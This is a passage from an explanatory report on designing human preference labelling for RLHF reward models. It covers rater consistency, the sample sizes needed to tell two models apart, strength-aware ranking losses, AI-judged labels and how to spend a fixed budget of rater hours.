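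Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone scored the same response inconsistently. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement problems and one a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers chose only inconsistent cases.

They also found that the errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. A consistency filter may therefore select strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

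The problem is probably smaller for plain comparisons. If raters have no preference and choose at random, the win rate approaches 50% and the reward gap approaches zero, as they should. But if these raters all rely on the same cue, such as the response's position on the screen, the labels will be biased, and collecting more won't remove the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences, so repeated questions are most useful for contested values and matters of tone.

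Having raters label the same items twice can't show whether they all judge by the same standard. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent but they will disagree with each other. High self-consistency with low agreement between raters therefore suggests that the instructions are unclear or that the raters want different things.

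### Judgments needed to tell two models apart

A developer who tries a new label format eventually has to find out whether it produced a better model. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgments that this takes. If one model wins a share $p$ of comparisons, ignoring ties, then

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A 60% win rate takes about 260 judgments, 55% about 1,050, and 52% nearly 6,600. At three minutes each, those 6,600 judgments take about 330 hours, so testing for a small improvement can easily cost more than collecting the training labels.

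Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six pairs, the win rate was within ten points of even, and the median pair among them would need about 500 decisive votes. These close pairs also produced more ties, with a median tie rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.4% across all 34 pairs. At the higher rate, getting 500 decisive votes takes about 630 votes.

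Lee reports that counting ties as half a win raises the required number of votes much further, but this increase comes from applying the same formula to a smaller margin. If a share $t$ of votes are ties, counting them as half-wins multiplies both the margin and the variance by $1-t$. A test that accounts for both changes needs the same number of votes as one that drops the ties.

Choosing prompts carefully helps only in some cases. Lee proves that when models differ by similar amounts on all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the votes among those kinds does substantially better than matching their natural mix. Curated prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. Results varied about a third less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, but MT-Bench covers a narrower range of uses.

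### Ranking comparisons by strength

Response times and agreement between raters can indicate preference strength without raters stating it. But a fast rater may spend less time on a close pair than a slow rater spends on an easy one, so raw times are misleading.

*ResponseRank* gets around this by comparing signals only within groups, such as comparisons by the same rater. In each group, it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the predicted reward gaps between winner and loser, listed in the order of the ranking, the loss is

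$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln \frac{e^{d_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{d_i}}$$

The 1 represents an artificial comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Including it trains the model to score every winner above its loser. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose a group has two comparisons with predicted gaps of 2 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 whichever preference is stronger. The ranking loss is 0.72 if the stronger preference has the larger gap, and 1.53 if it has the smaller one. The ranking loss uses only the order of the signals, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to convert seconds of hesitation into reward points.

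In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the plain loss with 61–83% of the data. The test on human labels used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one annotation per comparison and used different signals to rank the comparisons. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2 over 30 runs, with 95% intervals of about ±1–2 points.

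| Source of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |
| "Slight" or "clear", as stated by one rater | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did much worse than ignoring strength. The recorded times included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions, which probably hid any relationship with strength. Stated strength improved results by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Raters chose "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of the comparisons had no partner of a different strength and contributed only a plain label.

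Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped, but it requires four annotations per pair. The agreement score also gives a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so it is closer to an average of four stated grades than to a count of votes.

*ResponseRank* reports that this signal matches the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs, but that still takes 2.8 times as many annotations. At a similar labelling cost, it does much worse. With only 30% of the pairs, which takes 1.2 times as many annotations, the agreement version scored 41.2, compared with 52.6 for the plain loss on all the pairs. The method makes most sense when a developer already has several labels per pair for another reason.

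### Asking which preference is stronger

Raters can also compare preferences with each other. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, take two comparisons, often from different prompts, and ask which one shows the stronger preference. Their version of DPO then requires a larger gap for the stronger one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(d_s - m_w\big)$$

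Here $d_s$ is the implied reward gap for the stronger preference, and $m_w$ is the gap for the weaker one, clipped to a fixed range. Training treats $m_w$ as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin comes from the model's own rewards, so nobody has to choose a number for "much better".

Chittepu and colleagues first derived the labels from differences between AI-assigned scores in UltraFeedback. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on random pairs of preferences beat ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, as judged by a separate reward model. Using the score differences directly as margins gave 61.3%, which is within the error. They then asked GPT-4.1 to compare preferences from a set of 5,000, and this version won 62.2% of the time, against 56.9% for score margins. On AlpacaEval 2, the GPT-4.1 version scored 11.1%, score margins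 10.4% and ordinary DPO 7.7%, so only the gain over ordinary DPO is clear.

Another way of choosing the pairs, which matched every preference with two weaker ones, raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 71% to 80%. But accuracy was slightly higher still when the researchers replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, so the gain probably came from which comparisons the model saw most often rather than from the strength labels.

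None of these labels came from people. A human rater who hadn't seen the pairs would have to read two prompts and four responses to answer each question, which would be slow. Answering would be much faster just after the rater had judged both pairs. At two such questions per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would need 4,000 extra answers, or about 17 hours at 15 seconds each. Developers could also ask which improvement matters more, to address trade-offs between prompts directly.

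### Letting an AI judge supply the strength

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, grade pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-level scale. Training with these grades as margins raised a reward model's accuracy on the test set slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7%.

Newer AI judges can still miss what matters to a particular person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge given the participant's memories correctly predicted only 59.6% of the "much better" choices, so its estimates of preference strength for such pairs would hardly be reliable.

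AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal cost and found that win rates rose quickly with AI data, then levelled off. Human data took more than ten times the budget to catch up on helpfulness, and didn't catch up on summarisation within the budgets tested. The paper recommends starting with AI data and saving human labels for tasks where the better results they can eventually produce justify the cost. More data alone doesn't help much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, while adding curated data improved results.

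### What 100 hours can buy

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of rater time and a plain comparison takes three minutes. Raters can make 2,000 plain comparisons in that time. If grading adds 8% to the time per comparison, they can make 1,852 graded ones, so grading is worthwhile only if each label carries at least 8% more information.

Three minutes per comparison is a cautious assumption. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The 8% is the midpoint of the 6–10% extra time that labelers estimated they needed to state a payment. Whitfill and Slocum had these labelers type the amount into a box, and clicking a grade may be quicker. But 8% of a three-minute comparison is 14 seconds. If raters spent the same 14 seconds grading a comparison that otherwise took 30 seconds, the break-even point would rise to nearly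 50%.

The next table shows the effect of noisy grades. Each figure is the change in information about the size of the gap when the developer spends the 100 hours on graded comparisons instead of plain ones. The calculations assume logistic noise and four grades, with "much better" starting at a perceived gap of 2. In the lower rows, raters pick the winner as usual but sometimes choose between "slightly" and "much" at random, with equal odds.

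| Share of grades chosen at random | True gap 0 | True gap 1 | True gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9% | +37% | +141% |
| A quarter | +1% | +16% | +75% |
| Half | −4% | +3% | +29% |
| All | −7% | −7% | −7% |

On evenly matched pairs, grading is barely worthwhile even when every grade is meaningful, and if a quarter of the grades are random, nearly all the benefit disappears. On lopsided pairs, grading is worthwhile unless the grades are mostly noise. These figures are for a developer who knows how noisy the grades are. A developer who takes the grades at face value will also misjudge some of the gaps between responses.

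### Extra raters, ratings and votes

With three raters per pair, the 2,000 comparisons cover only 667 pairs. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. The developer can choose between 2,000 labels with about 600 errors and 667 labels with about 144. The larger set is usually better for training, because a reward model can average out errors across similar pairs and is trained on more kinds of response.

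Spreading the labelling budget over more items also worked better in research on emotion labels. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), it beat concentrating labels on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. The paper predicted how a panel would label emotions, so the exact figures may not carry over to comparisons of responses.

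Some repeated labels are still necessary, because a developer can't measure agreement without them. Ten of the 100 hours would be enough to have two raters label each of 100 pairs, which would estimate raw agreement with a standard error of about five percentage points. Several raters should also label each test pair, since labeling errors in the test set make it harder to see which training method works.

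*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves that collecting more labels from each rater can't remove the error that comes from having too few raters. Suppose differences in taste make a win rate vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five raters will typically be off by about 4.5 points, even if each one gives many labels. With 50 raters, the error falls to about 1.4 points.

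Rating both responses in a pair takes about as much reading as comparing them, so 100 hours would yield roughly 2,000 rated pairs. If scores and choices were equally noisy, the difference between two exact scores on an evenly matched pair would carry a third more information than a choice. That advantage disappears once the noise in the score difference is about 15% larger, and Shah and colleagues found that scores are often much noisier. Converting the scores into a winner doesn't solve this. As *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* points out, the argument that scores must contain at least as much information as comparisons assumes that people make the same errors in both.

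Ratings are a better use of labeling time when the developer wants to know whether responses are good enough, which plain comparisons can't show. If reading the prompt takes 30 seconds and a response takes 75, a rating takes 1.75 minutes, and labelers can give about 3,400 ratings in 100 hours.

Collecting user votes takes no rater time, but checking them does. Raters would need about 26 of the 100 hours to judge 300 responses with a thumbs-up, 300 with a thumbs-down and 300 with no vote. More votes also can't remove a bias in who votes. If uneven voting shifts the estimated gap between two responses by 0.4, that error will remain even with a million votes. With 25 plain comparisons of an evenly matched pair, the standard error is also 0.4, but it keeps shrinking as comparisons are added.
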